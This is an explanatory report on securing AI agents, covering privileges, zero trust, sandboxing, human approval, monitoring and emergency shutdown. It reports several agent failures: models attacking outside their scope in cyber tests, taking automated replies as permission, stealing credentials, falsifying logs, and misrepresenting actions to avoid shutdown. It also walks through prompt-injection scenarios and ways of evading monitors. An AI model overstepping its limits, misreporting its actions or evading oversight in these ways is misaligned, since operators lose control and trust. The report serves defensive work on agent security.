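Clear prohibitions helped but didn't stop every attack. After the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" to the summary, Mythos 5 still attacked in three of 25 samples. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for a newer OpenAI model, again in simulation and with the cyber filters off. In the ten scenarios that had provoked the most overstepping, GPT-6 Astra attacked outsiders in 26 of 50 samples. Adding one sentence to the instructions, saying that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope, reduced this to four of 49. That 8% failure rate is still high if a single failure can do serious damage.

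In the same ten scenarios, GPT-6 Astra requested permission for a specific action at least once in 82% of runs. No person was there to answer, so the harness sent its standard reply, "Please proceed to the next step using your best judgement". The model treated this as permission in 44% of runs, sometimes after noting that the message was automated. An operator who leaves an agent running overnight with an automatic reply could easily cause the same problem and end up with a record of approvals that nobody gave.

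### From cyber tests to ordinary work

In the OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI cases, people had told the agents to break into something and had removed filters that would normally hinder them. An agent that installs patches or summarises documents has no such instruction. Anthropic thinks the behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, and AISI saw no clear sign of it outside tests. The counts from these cases also don't show how often an everyday agent, such as one doing maintenance, would misbehave. Mythos 5 overstepped in nine of 43 runs on difficult and sometimes faulty challenges, while Anthropic's first search found six such runs among 141,006.

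Some of these conditions also occur in ordinary IT departments, which set impossible tasks by accident, leave connections open and forget to say what is off limits. An agent with broad access and a goal of patching every machine might face an update that can't work on an old server. A military unit that wanted an agent for offensive cyber work would probably need the same filters turned off, because they block such actions. AISI (2026) also argues that its findings matter beyond testing, since people increasingly give models long tasks without supervision.

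The simulated follow-up tests have a different weakness because models can sometimes tell they are in a simulation. A model might behave better because it suspects a safety test, or worse because it concludes that nobody can get hurt. This makes it hard to tell whether newer models are safer. In Anthropic's simulated version of a task with no permitted solution, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic suggests that better training may have helped, while AISI can't rule out that the newer models behaved better because they noticed the test, as XenoSpectrum reports. OpenAI's newer models did worse than its older ones. Souly and colleagues found that GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver malicious code in 29% of samples, compared with 6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5, although they tested GPT-5.5 on fewer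 scenarios.

The Australian gym booking is a better guide to everyday use, because the user wanted a place in a class and had not asked for an attack. The Australian Signals Directorate links the case to specification gaming, but the evidence is weak because the directorate relied on a single news report. As in the cyber incidents, the agent pursued its task by interfering with a system and a person outside that task.

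The directorate also warned organisations that agents might quickly find and exploit weaknesses in their online services. The warning applies even to a water company that has no agents of its own, because its customers may use agents on its website. An assistant asked to get an earlier repair appointment could try the same kind of shortcut as the one at the gym.

The published accounts of these incidents describe no attack by an agent on a power grid or a weapon system. The known targets were mostly software companies, online services and people who maintain open-source code. An engineer assessing the pump-control agent therefore has to extrapolate from failures in ordinary IT. The lack of a comparable case in a plant is only mildly reassuring, because it may just mean that few operators have given an agent access to their controls.

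## How agents are granted and lose privileges

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a scenario in which a company gave its purchasing agent broad access to reduce friction and evaluated those permissions only when it first deployed the agent. This was the company's main mistake, made before any attacker appeared. Other agents gradually came to trust whatever the purchasing agent sent them. The agencies want organisations to manage an agent's access continuously, from the day they register the agent until they withdraw its last key.

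### From identity to revocation

A computer can only give rights to an account it recognises, so granting privileges starts with identity. The agencies want developers to give every agent its own identity, backed by a cryptographic key or certificate. The agent's software signs a message with a secret key, and the other computer checks the signature with a matching public key, so the secret never crosses the network. Both sides of every connection should prove who they are, whether an agent is calling a service or another agent. If five agents share one account, a thief who copies its key can pose as any of them. The company also can't tell from the logs which agent changed a contract, or cut off one agent without stopping the other four.

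The organisation then enters the agent in a trusted registry, which lists every authorised agent and its role. Systems refuse any agent or key that is not on the list, and staff regularly compare the list with the agents that are running. Without a registry, an agent left over from a cancelled trial could keep its access for years, and an agent planted by an attacker might go unnoticed. Sub-agents make the comparison harder, because some may exist for only a few seconds. The organisation has to register them automatically or let them work under the parent agent's identity, and sharing an identity brings back some of the problems of a shared account.

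Each registered agent should get only the minimum scope for its job, which the agencies define as "the exact resources, operations and timeframes needed". For example, a purchasing agent might be allowed to read the contract for its current order, but not to edit it or read other contracts. If the company doesn't limit the agent's scope, anyone who can influence the agent can use its excess privileges, making it a confused deputy.

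The agencies want an agent's credentials to expire when the job is complete. For high-impact actions, they recommend just-in-time credentials, which a system issues only when the agent needs them. If someone finds a permanent key in a log file, they can use it until somebody notices the theft. A key that expires after 15 minutes would be useless to them by the next day. Agents can also steal credentials, as Claude Mythos 5 did in the PyPI incident.

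Turner reports that the British advice of August also suggests using a proxy to add the credential to a request after it leaves the agent. The agent never holds the credential and so can't leak it, but an attacker who controls the agent can still send requests through the proxy.

Even a valid credential should not be enough to authorise a request, because circumstances may have changed since the system issued it. The agencies therefore want agents to prove their identity again before every privileged call, and want a new authorisation decision for every request. The customer-support agent lacked this check and relied on a permission stored at start-up.

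Agents also pass work to each other, and some access has to go with it. The joint guide calls for delegated access to have an expiry time and for a record of the "grant chain", meaning who gave which rights to whom. Suppose an employee asks the purchasing agent for 50 laptops, and it asks a second agent to check the supplier's credit. The record should show the employee, both agents, the right to read one credit file and the time that right ends. Without an expiry time, the second agent could keep reading the file indefinitely, and if there were no record, nobody could later work out whose authority it had acted on.

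A recorded chain can also protect against a confused deputy, if the system checks the rights of the person at the start of the chain as well as the agent's. In the firewall scenario, the device checked only the agent's account. If it had also checked the employee's rights, it would have blocked the deletion of the logs, because the employee was not in the privileged IT group. This check doesn't stop an attack hidden in a supplier's email, because the employee who started that task is a real buyer with valid rights.

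Standards for granting and revoking agents' privileges are still missing. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 128 papers on agent security published up to October 2025 and found no settled answer on whether to attribute an action to the human operator, the agent or a temporary identity for the task. Platforms also issue, delegate and revoke credentials in incompatible ways. If a company uses agents from three suppliers to handle one purchase, it may end up with three partial records of it.

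The last step is revocation. The agencies want elevated rights to end as soon as the sub-task that needed them is finished. Otherwise, an agent accumulates more access with every project. They also recommend automatic rules that restrict an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly. Cancelling a key may not be enough, because a session opened with it can stay active. The British centre counts such sessions among an agent's credentials, so a company needs to be able to close them too.

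### How zero trust handles one request

Zero trust is a security design that checks every request, wherever it comes from. Older networks relied on a strong outer boundary and trusted almost everything inside it. *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020) compares this to an airport, where everyone who has passed the security checkpoint is trusted in the boarding area. Zero trust moves the checkpoint as close as possible to each resource to keep the trusted area behind it small.

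Their paper is a guideline from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In its model, a policy decision point decides whether to allow a request, and a policy enforcement point carries out the decision. The decision point consists of a policy engine, which makes the choice, and a policy administrator, which acts on it. If a purchasing agent wants to read a contract, the request goes through these steps:

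1. The agent sends the request to a gateway in front of the contract database. The gateway is the enforcement point, and the agent should have no other route to the data.
2. The gateway passes the request to the policy administrator, which forwards it to the policy engine.
3. The engine looks up the agent's identity and rights, the condition of the machine it runs on, the rules for that contract and any current threat reports.
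4. The engine approves or refuses the request and logs its decision.
5. If the engine approves, the administrator issues any credential the session needs and tells the gateway to open a connection.
6. The gateway monitors the connection and closes it when the work is finished or the administrator withdraws approval.

The engine can evaluate each request separately or take the agent's recent history into account. Evaluating requests separately is faster, but can miss an attack that stays within the agent's role. An engine that checks history might detect that an agent which normally reads ten contracts a day has just requested 400. Checking history probably works less well for agents than for people with regular habits, because an agent may do the same job differently each time.

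The NIST model described by Rose and colleagues is looser than the joint guide in one respect. It grants access by the session and allows the check to have taken place only "sometime recently". An agent can make hundreds of calls in one session, so a great deal can go wrong before the next check. The joint guide closes this gap with a decision on each request, which adds some delay and puts a heavier load on the decision point.

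The joint guide recommends role-based permissions, whereas Rose and colleagues, writing for NIST, want organisations to assign privileges individually and not simply because an account fits a role. Individual assignment seems safer for agents, since two agents with the role "purchasing" may have quite different tools.

Zero trust also makes the decision point a tempting target. An attacker or careless administrator who changes its rules can give access to every resource behind it, and an outage can stop the whole organisation from working. NIST worked with 24 collaborators on *Implementing a Zero Trust Architecture*, a voluntary guide with example systems that companies can copy.

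Rose and colleagues warned in 2020 that an attacker might trick a software agent into doing something the attacker had no right to do, and that agents might face weaker login checks than people, such as a single key where a person needs a password and a code. A company can fix the login checks, but zero trust alone can't stop an attacker from tricking an agent. If a hijacked purchasing agent requests a contract it is allowed to read, the policy engine will probably approve the request, because the agent's identity, credential and permissions are all valid.

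### Why agents may not change their own privileges

The joint guide prohibits agents from modifying their own privileges. An agent that could do so would be limited only by what it could grant itself, however narrow its initial privileges were. An attacker would need only one successful prompt injection to make the agent give itself more access, and could then use that access for the rest of the attack.

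An agent might also widen its own access without an attacker's involvement. It can treat a missing permission as an obstacle to its goal, much as OpenAI's agents treated the scorer they tried to fool in July. For example, an agent that can't install a patch because it lacks administrator rights might sensibly conclude, from its goal alone, that it should get them.

A ban on agents expanding their own privileges must also cover indirect routes. An agent could create a sub-agent with more rights, edit the policy engine's rules file or add a new key to the registry. The company should therefore block these routes. The agent can still ask for more access, as long as a person or a separate system decides whether to grant it.

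Some agents, such as those at an IT help desk, change other accounts' privileges as part of their job. The ban on agents changing their own privileges allows this, but two such agents could raise each other's. A company can prevent this by blocking help-desk agents from changing the privileges of any agent's account.

### The purchasing agent with these controls

Suppose the company in the agencies' scenario starts over and gives the purchasing agent its own key and an entry in the registry. The agent can read the contract for the current order, place orders of up to $500 and write to approved suppliers, but it can't edit contracts or approve payments. A separate system pays small invoices that match both an order and a delivery record, and a person approves the rest. The delivery-tracking tool, which the attacker will take over, has its own identity and may only look up parcels.

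When the attacker takes over the tool, the tool's key now gives access only to parcel records. The attacker then hides instructions in the tool's answers, telling the agent to raise the price in a contract. If the agent obeys, its request goes to the gateway in front of the contract system. The policy engine finds that the agent has no right to edit contracts, and the gateway refuses the request. The log shows the agent, the task and the employee who started it. An automatic rule then suspends the agent's access until someone investigates.

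Other agents should also stop trusting the purchasing agent's messages just because of who sent them. A signature proves that a message came from the agent and that nobody altered it on the way, but not that its contents are true. The payment system therefore compares each invoice with a delivery record that neither the purchasing agent nor the tracking tool can change.

The attacker can no longer rewrite the company's contracts but can still do some harm. The agent might order unneeded goods from an approved supplier, or reveal the terms of the one contract it is reading. If it handles 40 orders a week, the company could spend up to $20,000 on such goods in a week before anyone notices.

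A company can estimate the improvement by multiplying the number of permissions each agent holds by the hours it holds them. If the original agent held 12 permissions all week, its exposure was 12 × 168 = 2,016 permission-hours. If the new one holds 3 permissions for 15 minutes in each of 40 tasks, its exposure is 3 × 0.25 × 40 = 30 permission-hours, a reduction of more than 98%.

This measure doesn't account for how powerful each permission is. The right to read the canteen menu for a week counts as 168 permission-hours, while the right to change suppliers' bank details for 15 minutes counts as 0.25. The measure also gives every hour equal weight. That is reasonable for a stolen key, which a thief might use at any time, but an agent reads a malicious invoice while it has the permissions to process invoices. Short-lived credentials therefore protect better against theft than against prompt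 injection.

### Privilege rules in the UK, Singapore and China

Least privilege for agents has support well beyond the Five Eyes. As of July 2026 it was still advice, not binding regulation. The British, Singaporean and Chinese versions differ in emphasis.

In May, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to give agents the minimum access for the shortest time and to revoke elevated access once a task is complete, according to Infosecurity Magazine. This advice drew on ETSI EN 304 223, an international standard for AI security. The magazine also reports that the August advice added a distinct identity for each agent.

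Singapore's guidance focuses more on tools and accountability. In its framework for agentic AI, the Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government agency, tells developers to limit the tools available to each agent and enforce the limit with strong authentication. It also wants organisations to extend identity management to agents, so that they can track each agent's behaviour and identify who is accountable for it. In a draft, the country's Cyber Security Agency adds that organisations should tailor privileges to each agent within a system.

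China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology says agents should not use administrator privileges at all. An administrator account can usually install software, read every file and change other accounts' rights, so an agent that has one can undo many other controls. A Chinese industry alliance also recommends regularly reviewing the permissions of agents like OpenClaw, an open-source agent that spread rapidly in early 2026. OpenClaw can run directly on a person's computer with all of that person's permissions.

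The ban on administrator rights is easier to check than a rule about "minimum" access, because an auditor can look up the account type. It is also cruder, because the original purchasing agent could have approved fraudulent payments without administrator rights, while a patch installer may need them to do its job. A company that follows the Chinese advice could have the agent choose the patches and a conventional program install only those on a fixed approved list.

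The Cyberspace Administration of China is also planning a central national platform where people can look up an agent's developer, declared capabilities and compliance certificates. The joint guide's registry, by contrast, belongs to a single organisation and controls access to that organisation's systems. A national register would help outsiders identify an unfamiliar agent, but each organisation would still have to decide what that agent may do on its own network.

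### When harmless permissions combine

A review that looks at each agent's permissions separately can miss what several agents could do together. Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, argues that least privilege is insufficient for this reason. In one of the paper's examples, one agent requests access to a restricted release and another decides whether to grant it. The requesting agent cannot approve anything, but it writes the evidence that the deciding agent reads. An attacker who takes over the requesting agent may therefore be able to get access with false evidence, even though neither agent's permissions look excessive.

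This problem is older than AI agents. Companies have long separated the person who raises an invoice from the person who pays it, and the joint guide recommends separation of duties for agents too. Agents make the problem worse because they exchange free text, any of which can contain an instruction.

Parisel proposes a formal test. It places a company's resources in a tree, with the whole company at depth 0, its main branches at depth 1 and so on. For two permissions a and b on different resources, the distance is

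d(a, b) = F / 2^(2D + 1)

D is the depth of the smallest branch that contains both resources. F is a multiplier between 1 and 2, set by the more sensitive of the two. Two permissions on the same resource have a distance of 0. Parisel calls this distance a "compositional blast radius", but it measures how far apart two permissions are in the organisation, not how much damage they could do. The worked example produces these values:

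| Location of the two resources | D | Distance if F = 1.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Same division of Finance | 3 | 0.014 |
| Different divisions of Finance | 2 | 0.055 |
| Finance and Engineering, both in the Operations branch | 1 | 0.219 |
| Operations branch and Corporate branch | 0 | 0.875 |

The other definitions build on this distance:

- Agent U *meets* agent V if U can write to something that V can read, or if the two can message each other.
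- U *influences* V if they meet and the largest distance between anything U can write and anything V can read is at least a threshold, θ. If they can message each other, the distances between all their permissions count.
- An agent's *effective autonomy* consists of its own permissions and those of every agent it can influence, directly or through others.
- Two agents can *collude* if one has the authority to approve the other's access and either of them can influence the other. They can also collude if influence between them connects areas that company policy keeps apart.

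A system satisfies least autonomy if it meets three conditions. The distance between any two permissions in an agent's effective autonomy must not exceed a limit, τ. The company must have explicitly approved every link through which one agent influences another. It must be impossible for any two agents to collude.

Parisel sets θ at 0.21875, the unrounded distance between Finance and Engineering, and τ at 0.5. With these values the model correctly flags the requesting and deciding agents, but the pair reaches the threshold only because the deciding agent can also read a deployment policy in Engineering, which plays no part in the approval. If the company removes that access, the largest distance drops to 1.75/32, or about 0.055, and the model stops flagging the pair even though the requesting agent can still supply false evidence.

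Any two agents that work only in Finance can escape the test in the same way. Even at maximum sensitivity, their permissions are at most 2/32 = 0.0625 apart, well below the threshold. One could prepare invoices and the other approve payments, and the model would not flag them unless an agent outside Finance connected them. This is the kind of fraud separation of duties is supposed to prevent.

Merging two agents can also make a warning disappear. In another pair that the model flags, one agent can write wire transfers and signing authorisations, and the other can read the authorisations and a release manifest. If the company merges them, the new agent holds every permission the pair held but passes all three conditions, because its permissions are at most 0.21875 apart, it influences no other agent, and collusion requires two agents. Parisel would report this separately as a separation-of-duty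 problem, which is not one of the formal conditions. Even a single agent with every permission in Operations would meet the distance limit, because no two of those permissions could be more than 2/8 = 0.25 apart.

The scores depend heavily on details that have little to do with security. If the company moved Finance from the Operations branch to the Corporate branch, its distance from Engineering would rise from 0.219 to 0.875, although no agent could do anything new. The paper is also inconsistent about the threshold. The text at one point requires influence to exceed θ, but the formal definition requires it only to reach θ. Three of the four influence links in the example are exactly θ, so both collusion warnings would disappear under the stricter wording.

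Parisel acknowledges some of these weaknesses, including that the model treats reading a resource and deleting it as zero distance apart. The paper presents the model as a way to find arrangements that deserve a review, not as proof that an attack would work. It leaves the accuracy of the warnings to future research.

Setting θ to 0 would restore the warning missed in the first test, because every meeting would then count as influence. But the company would have many more links to review, a coordinator that messages every agent would connect them all, and the distance formula would no longer be used to detect collusion. The most useful part of the theory is therefore the simpler work of mapping which agents can write what others read, marking who can approve what, and looking for paths between them. For the rebuilt purchasing agent, this map would show whether the person or system that approves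 payments relies on anything the agent writes.

### The cost of narrow access

Narrow privileges make an agent less useful. Much of an agent's value comes from working out the steps for itself, so nobody can list in advance every file and tool it will need. Kim and colleagues report that splitting an agent into isolated parts with separate privileges makes it somewhat less useful, and that nobody has a reliable method for choosing the parts. They also find that access rules are so complicated that even technical users can grant too much access by mistake.

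The people who grant permissions also have an incentive to grant too many. A missing permission stops work and draws a complaint the same day, while an unnecessary one causes no visible trouble unless an incident occurs.

A company can limit an agent's privileges by comparing the permissions it holds with those it has used in the past month and removing the rest. This will occasionally remove a permission the agent still needs, such as access to a rarely used ledger at the end of the financial year. A short-term permission solves this, and the mistake is much easier to correct than a fraudulent payment.

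An agent blocked by tight limits may look for another way to reach its goal, as some of OpenAI's agents did in July. The joint guide recommends that agents stop and refer uncertain cases to a person, and they should do the same when they are refused access. If the agent has a good reason for needing access, the company can grant it for that task only and let it expire afterwards.

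## Isolation, human approval and emergency shutdown

An agent with narrow privileges can still misuse the ones it has. The rebuilt purchasing agent could order goods nobody needs, and a patch installer can break every machine it has permission to patch. Organisations therefore need further controls. Isolation limits what the agent can reach, human approval prevents it from taking its most dangerous actions on its own, monitoring detects harm that these two controls fail to prevent, and a shutdown stops the harm from growing.

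### Isolation

A sandbox is an isolated environment, usually a virtual machine or container, that limits what a program can reach. It behaves like a separate computer with its own files. An agent that wipes the disk inside a sandbox destroys only the sandbox's contents, and the operator can start a new one in minutes. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Britain's NCSC, in its August advice, recommended robust sandboxes for higher-risk agents and told organisations not to rely solely on the safeguards inside a model or agent framework.

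Where possible, the centre wants the operator to block all network connections by default and open only those on an allowlist. For the patch installer, the list might contain the company's patch server and the computers due for an update. If the agent obeys a hidden instruction to send files to an attacker's website, it cannot connect to that site.

An agent can still misuse a connection that the list permits. In OpenAI's July test, agents left messages for each other in a shared software repository. The British centre also suggests service-aware proxies, which check what a request would do as well as where it is going. Such a proxy could let an agent download a package from the repository but not upload one.

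The American agencies NIST, NSA and CISA give similar advice in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which deals mainly with agents in training and testing. They recommend limiting communication between agents to intended channels and using single-use infrastructure, which the operator discards after a task. Discarding it removes any notes or hidden programs that one agent might have left for a later one.

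The British advice also calls for separating, where possible, the environment where the agent runs its commands, the supporting infrastructure, and the inference service, which runs the model. If all three share a machine, an agent that breaks out of its sandbox may be able to reach the stored credentials and the model. The American agencies are particularly worried about agents copying a model or using one through a channel that nobody monitors. A company that rents its model from a supplier already has the inference service on someone else's computers, but it still has to separate the other two.

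In the joint guide, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend putting agents in enclaves with no write access to logs. One way is to send each event to a separate server that accepts new entries but doesn't allow changes or deletions. OpenAI's agents falsified some records of their own actions. This design would stop an agent from rewriting an entry afterwards, but not from reporting something false in the first place, so the gateway and the devices the agent works on should keep logs too.

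None of these barriers is completely reliable. NIST, NSA and CISA tell organisations to expect that agents will "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". That is a much more pessimistic assumption than most companies make about their office software, but it seems reasonable after the sandbox escapes of 2026.

In November, the Australian Signals Directorate released a separate publication on containment, *Securing AI testing environments*. It covers tests in which agents can run code or use tools, credentials or networks, and tests in which developers have weakened a model's safeguards to see what it can do. Like the British centre, the directorate warns against relying solely on built-in safeguards. It also warns that prompts telling an agent to stay inside the test are not enough.

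The publication doesn't cover everyday production use, so a water company that already uses a patch installer has to rely on the joint guide. The guide's section on isolation recommends only dividing the network, keeping high-risk agents apart and protecting the logs. Much of the advice for tests would also apply in production, but a production agent can't work only on copies, as a test agent can, because it has to change real systems. Even if isolation keeps the patch installer away from payroll, a bad patch can still harm the laptops it updates.

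### Rating actions

The agencies behind the joint guide recommend classifying an agent's actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility, and then choosing safeguards to match. They leave the scale to each organisation. For the patch installer, a company might arrive at ratings like these:

| Action | Impact of a mistake | Likelihood of a mistake | Reversibility | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
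| Read a laptop's software version | Very low | Low | Nothing to reverse | None |
| Install an approved patch on one laptop | Low | Moderate | Easy | None |
| Install it on all office computers | Moderate | Moderate | Possible but slow | Other agents |
| Reset a main server | High | Moderate | Possible, but the lost hours are gone | Other agents and a person |
| Delete firewall logs | High | Low | Impossible without a copy | Other agents and a person |

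Many organisations calculate risk by multiplying impact by likelihood, but this works badly for deciding which agent actions need human approval. If each factor is scored from 1 to 5, patching one laptop might score 2 × 3 = 6 and deleting logs 5 × 1 = 5. The patch would then get more scrutiny than the deletion, which can destroy evidence. It is safer to require approval for any serious, irreversible action, however unlikely a mistake seems.

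The rules also have to count repeated actions. An agent could patch all 2,000 of a company's laptops one at a time without performing any single action that needs approval. The company could prevent this by requiring approval once the agent has changed, say, 20 machines in an hour.

According to the joint guide, system designers or operators, rather than the agent, should decide when an action needs approval. An agent that decided for itself could misjudge the danger, as Claude Mythos 5 did, or treat approval as an obstacle to its goal. The agencies want a mechanism that stops an agent approved for low-risk work from moving into riskier activities by itself. In practice, the agent must not be able to edit the list of actions that need approval or the software that enforces it.

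### From agents' approval to a person's

The joint guide sets out two levels of approval. Actions with moderate stakes need the agreement of several agents, and those with high stakes also need a person's approval. The agencies give system resets, outbound network connections and deletion of critical records as examples of where to put a human checkpoint.

The value of using several agents to check requests depends on whether they make different mistakes. If two agents each miss 10% of harmful requests and their mistakes are independent, only 1% of harmful requests will get past both. If they run on the same model and read the same misleading document, they may make the same mistakes, in which case the second agent adds almost nothing. The joint guide warns that a compromised agent can exploit "trust and consensus mechanisms". In July, hundreds of OpenAI's agents joined the same attack.

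A company can make the checks more independent by using models from different vendors. It can also keep outside text away from the checking agents by showing them only the structured request, such as the name of the tool, the target and the number of records. An instruction hidden in a supplier's email is then less likely to reach them, but they may also miss a clue in the email that the request is fraudulent.

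### A request to delete logs

The agencies give one category of request special treatment. Organisations should quarantine any request to delete logs or audit records until a person has reviewed and approved it. With the recommended controls, the insider's request in the firewall scenario might go like this:

1. The model responds to the employee's message with two tool calls, one to install the patch and one to delete the logs. The harness compares both with a list that the designers wrote.
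2. The patch is on the list of permitted actions, so installation goes ahead. The harness puts the deletion in quarantine.
3. A checking agent compares the request with company policy. The policy requires staff to keep firewall logs for a year, and these are three days old, so it recommends refusal.
4. The harness sends the request to a member of the security team. The screen shows the employee's name, the number of entries, their dates and whether a copy exists.
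5. The reviewer refuses. The harness records the refusal and tells the agent to carry on without the deletion.
6. The security team asks the employee why they wanted the logs gone.

The last step may be the most valuable. The agencies want organisations to prioritise reviewing actions that a person has refused, and an attempt to erase firewall logs from three days ago is a good reason to investigate what happened that day.

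The reviewer must not be the person who made the request, or the insider could approve their own request. The harness should build the approval screen from the tool call, not from the agent's explanation. The agent could truthfully describe the deletion as "routine maintenance to free up disk space", and a busy reviewer might approve it.

Quarantine works only if the harness recognises the request. The agent might run a general command that deletes old files from the folder containing the logs, rather than use a tool called "delete logs". A rule that looks for the tool's name would miss this. The enclave without write access to logs would still prevent the deletion, because the device holding the logs would reject the command whatever its wording.

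Together, the two controls let the agent request a deletion but never carry one out. If the reviewer approves, a separate log-management program should delete exactly the entries the reviewer saw. Otherwise an agent could get approval to delete a hundred entries and then delete a million.

### Reviewers who stop reading

The value of human approval depends on how carefully the reviewer reads each request. Someone who has approved 50 sensible requests in a row has little reason to read the next one closely. Security staff call this approval fatigue. It increases as an agent becomes more reliable, because bad requests become rarer and checking seems more pointless.

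In their joint guide, the agencies treat human oversight as essential, but they don't give figures for how often reviewers catch harmful requests or how many requests one person can handle. The incidents of 2026 provide only anecdotal evidence. One maintainer refused Mythos 5's malicious code despite pressure from fake identities, which suggests that careful people can be a real barrier, but a single refusal doesn't show how many other maintainers would have done the same.

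The number of approval requests affects how well a person can review them. If an agent takes 400 actions a day and a person spends one minute on each, the reviews take six hours and 40 minutes. Nobody will do that properly for long. If the rating system sends only eight of those actions for review, the reviewer can spend five minutes on each and finish in 40 minutes. The rating system then becomes critical, because the reviewer never sees a dangerous action that the system has classed as harmless.

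A company can test its reviewers by planting fake requests that they ought to refuse. The agencies recommend something similar, advising regular assessments of whether an agent can get past safeguards, including "human-in-the-loop processes". If reviewers approve six out of 20 planted requests, the measured miss rate is 30%, although with so few tests the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 12% to 54%. Even so, a manager would know that the checkpoint needs work. The harness would have to block the planted actions even after a reviewer approved them.

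The result should affect how much the company relies on approval. If the reviewer misses 30% of harmful requests and judges each one separately, an attacker who can get four different harmful requests to the reviewer has a 1 − 0.7⁴ = 76% chance that at least one is approved. In practice, the first refusal should put everyone on guard, but only if refusals trigger an investigation and the attacker can't quietly try again.

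### Do agents act too fast for people to check?

Critics of human oversight can point to the joint guide, in which the agencies acknowledge that agents' processes "can outpace human monitoring capability". Johnson (2026) reports in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* that Chris Painter, the president of METR, told Congress in October that AI developers had come to rely almost entirely on other AI systems to monitor and restrain models during tests. He said this was because of the volume of data. A water company is unlikely to monitor its agents well if AI developers can't monitor their own.

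The objection that agents act too fast for human oversight is strong when a person is monitoring an agent and hoping to step in. It is much weaker when the agent needs approval before it acts, because it has to wait however fast it is. Waiting causes delay, but ten minutes rarely matters when deleting records or resetting a server, so the objection is mostly a reason for organisations to reserve approval for a small number of serious actions.

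An operator can also slow the agent down with rate limits, which the agencies suggest using to cap how much an agent can do in a given time. If an agent can delete 500 records a second and an operator needs five minutes to notice and stop it, the company could lose 150,000 records. With a limit of ten deletions a minute, it would lose 50. A few deletions a minute are enough for most office work.

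Where even that is too slow, software has to stop the agent. NIST, NSA and CISA want organisations to write a policy that sets out responses to particular situations and to build systems that enforce it automatically. For example, a rule might suspend any agent that tries to contact an address outside its allowlist three times in a minute. Simple rules like this act at machine speed and don't depend on another model's judgement, but they catch only what someone anticipated.

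AI monitors can recognise a wider range of problems, but the reasoning of the agent they watch can mislead them, as it did Anthropic's monitors in the PyPI case. Johnson reports that the American guidance cautions against relying solely on AI systems for monitoring. However, the passage he quotes is about testing the controls, which the agencies want both people and AI systems to do. Security and AI experts told his publication, CyberScoop, that combining human oversight, technical controls and AI works best.

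Waiting for approval is still dangerous in some jobs. An agent that defends a network may have only seconds to cut off an infected computer before the infection spreads. The company can approve such an action in advance if it is easy to reverse. Disconnecting one laptop would qualify, since a technician can reconnect it after a false alarm, but disconnecting the whole head office probably would not. The argument about speed is therefore strongest for actions that are both urgent and irreversible, which an agent covered by the agencies' low-risk rule should rarely face.

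### What to monitor

The agencies want operators to monitor everything an agent does, including its internal processes. Their list covers users' prompts, tool calls, memory, the model's reasoning, its decisions and the resulting actions. Operators should also log changes to an agent's identity and privileges, and which tools supplied which information.

Monitoring records are more useful when they are compared. The joint guide recommends using several independent monitoring systems to check the agent's own reports against system logs, and looking for differences between the agent's stated intentions and its actions. Suppose the patch installer reports that it has updated 200 laptops. The laptops' logs confirm this, but the gateway's log also shows a connection to the personnel database. The agent's report is accurate but incomplete, and only comparing it with the logs reveals the omission.

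Another check compares the agent's current goal with the one its owners approved. The goal can drift during a long job because each summary the harness makes of earlier work may lose or change something. An agent told to patch office computers during a weekend might, after many hours and several summaries, be planning to replace the servers' login system. A monitor that checks the stated goal before each new stage may catch this before the agent does anything irreversible.

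The agencies point out that an agent's tools may operate outside the monitored system. For example, a company may know that its agent called an outside translation service but not what that service did with the text. Blocking network connections by default helps here too, because the operator must at least decide which tools the agent may contact.

The volume of logs makes them difficult to store, so the agencies advise methods that save space without losing critical information. A company might keep every tool call and refusal for a year but delete the model's full reasoning after a month. If an investigation begins in the second month, the investigators will know what the agent did but have less evidence of why.

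The British centre wants all of this to be part of the organisation's normal security operations and incident response, so an alert about an agent should reach the same team as an alert about a hacker. In many large companies that team works at night and on weekends, when the group that built the agent is often off duty.

### Stopping an agent

An emergency shutdown needs a person with the authority to order it. The British centre calls for named responsibility for an agent's operation and the ability to halt its activity immediately. Naming who is responsible matters because stopping an agent can be expensive. If the purchasing agent goes offline for a day, deliveries may be late. A junior technician who sees something odd at 2 a.m. may therefore hesitate to stop it unless the rules clearly permit them to. It makes sense to let many people stop an agent while limiting who can restart it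 to a few.

According to Johnson, the American guidance calls for shutdown policies that govern when to take a model or test offline. It also calls for senior executives, once informed of the risks, to be more closely involved in decisions to pause or restart a project. Their involvement seems right for a restart, which is rarely urgent, but waiting for an executive before an emergency stop would use up the time when stopping does the most good.

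Pressing "stop" on the agent's control screen may not be enough. The joint guide mentions that an agent may misrepresent its actions to avoid a shutdown, and parts of the system can keep working even if the agent cooperates. An operator has to cut several things:

- **The connection to the model.** Without it, the harness gets no new decisions. A script that the agent started five minutes ago will keep running, however.
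- **Network access.** This keeps running scripts from reaching other systems. The British advice specifically includes both network access and communication with model infrastructure.
- **Credentials and open sessions.** Besides open sessions, the British centre's list includes keys for software services, keys for remote login and permissions to act through a user's account. Some of these may work from another machine, so cutting off the agent's own machine doesn't disable them.
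- **Sub-agents, triggers and scheduled jobs.** A sub-agent may have its own connections, and a trigger could start the agent again at midnight.

The order of these steps depends on the circumstances, but cutting the network first usually makes sense because it takes one command and limits the harm from everything else. The operator should avoid wiping the sandbox straight away, since it may hold evidence investigators need. Freezing it preserves the files and the agent's memory.

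Preparation makes all this much easier. Saul (2026), who manages the team at Amazon Web Services that helps customers respond to security incidents, recommends listing an AI system's keys, service accounts and delegation tokens before anything goes wrong. He also recommends mapping how data flows through the system, recording how it tends to fail, and drawing up a decision tree for containment that shows what the organisation can isolate without breaking production and the consequences of doing nothing.

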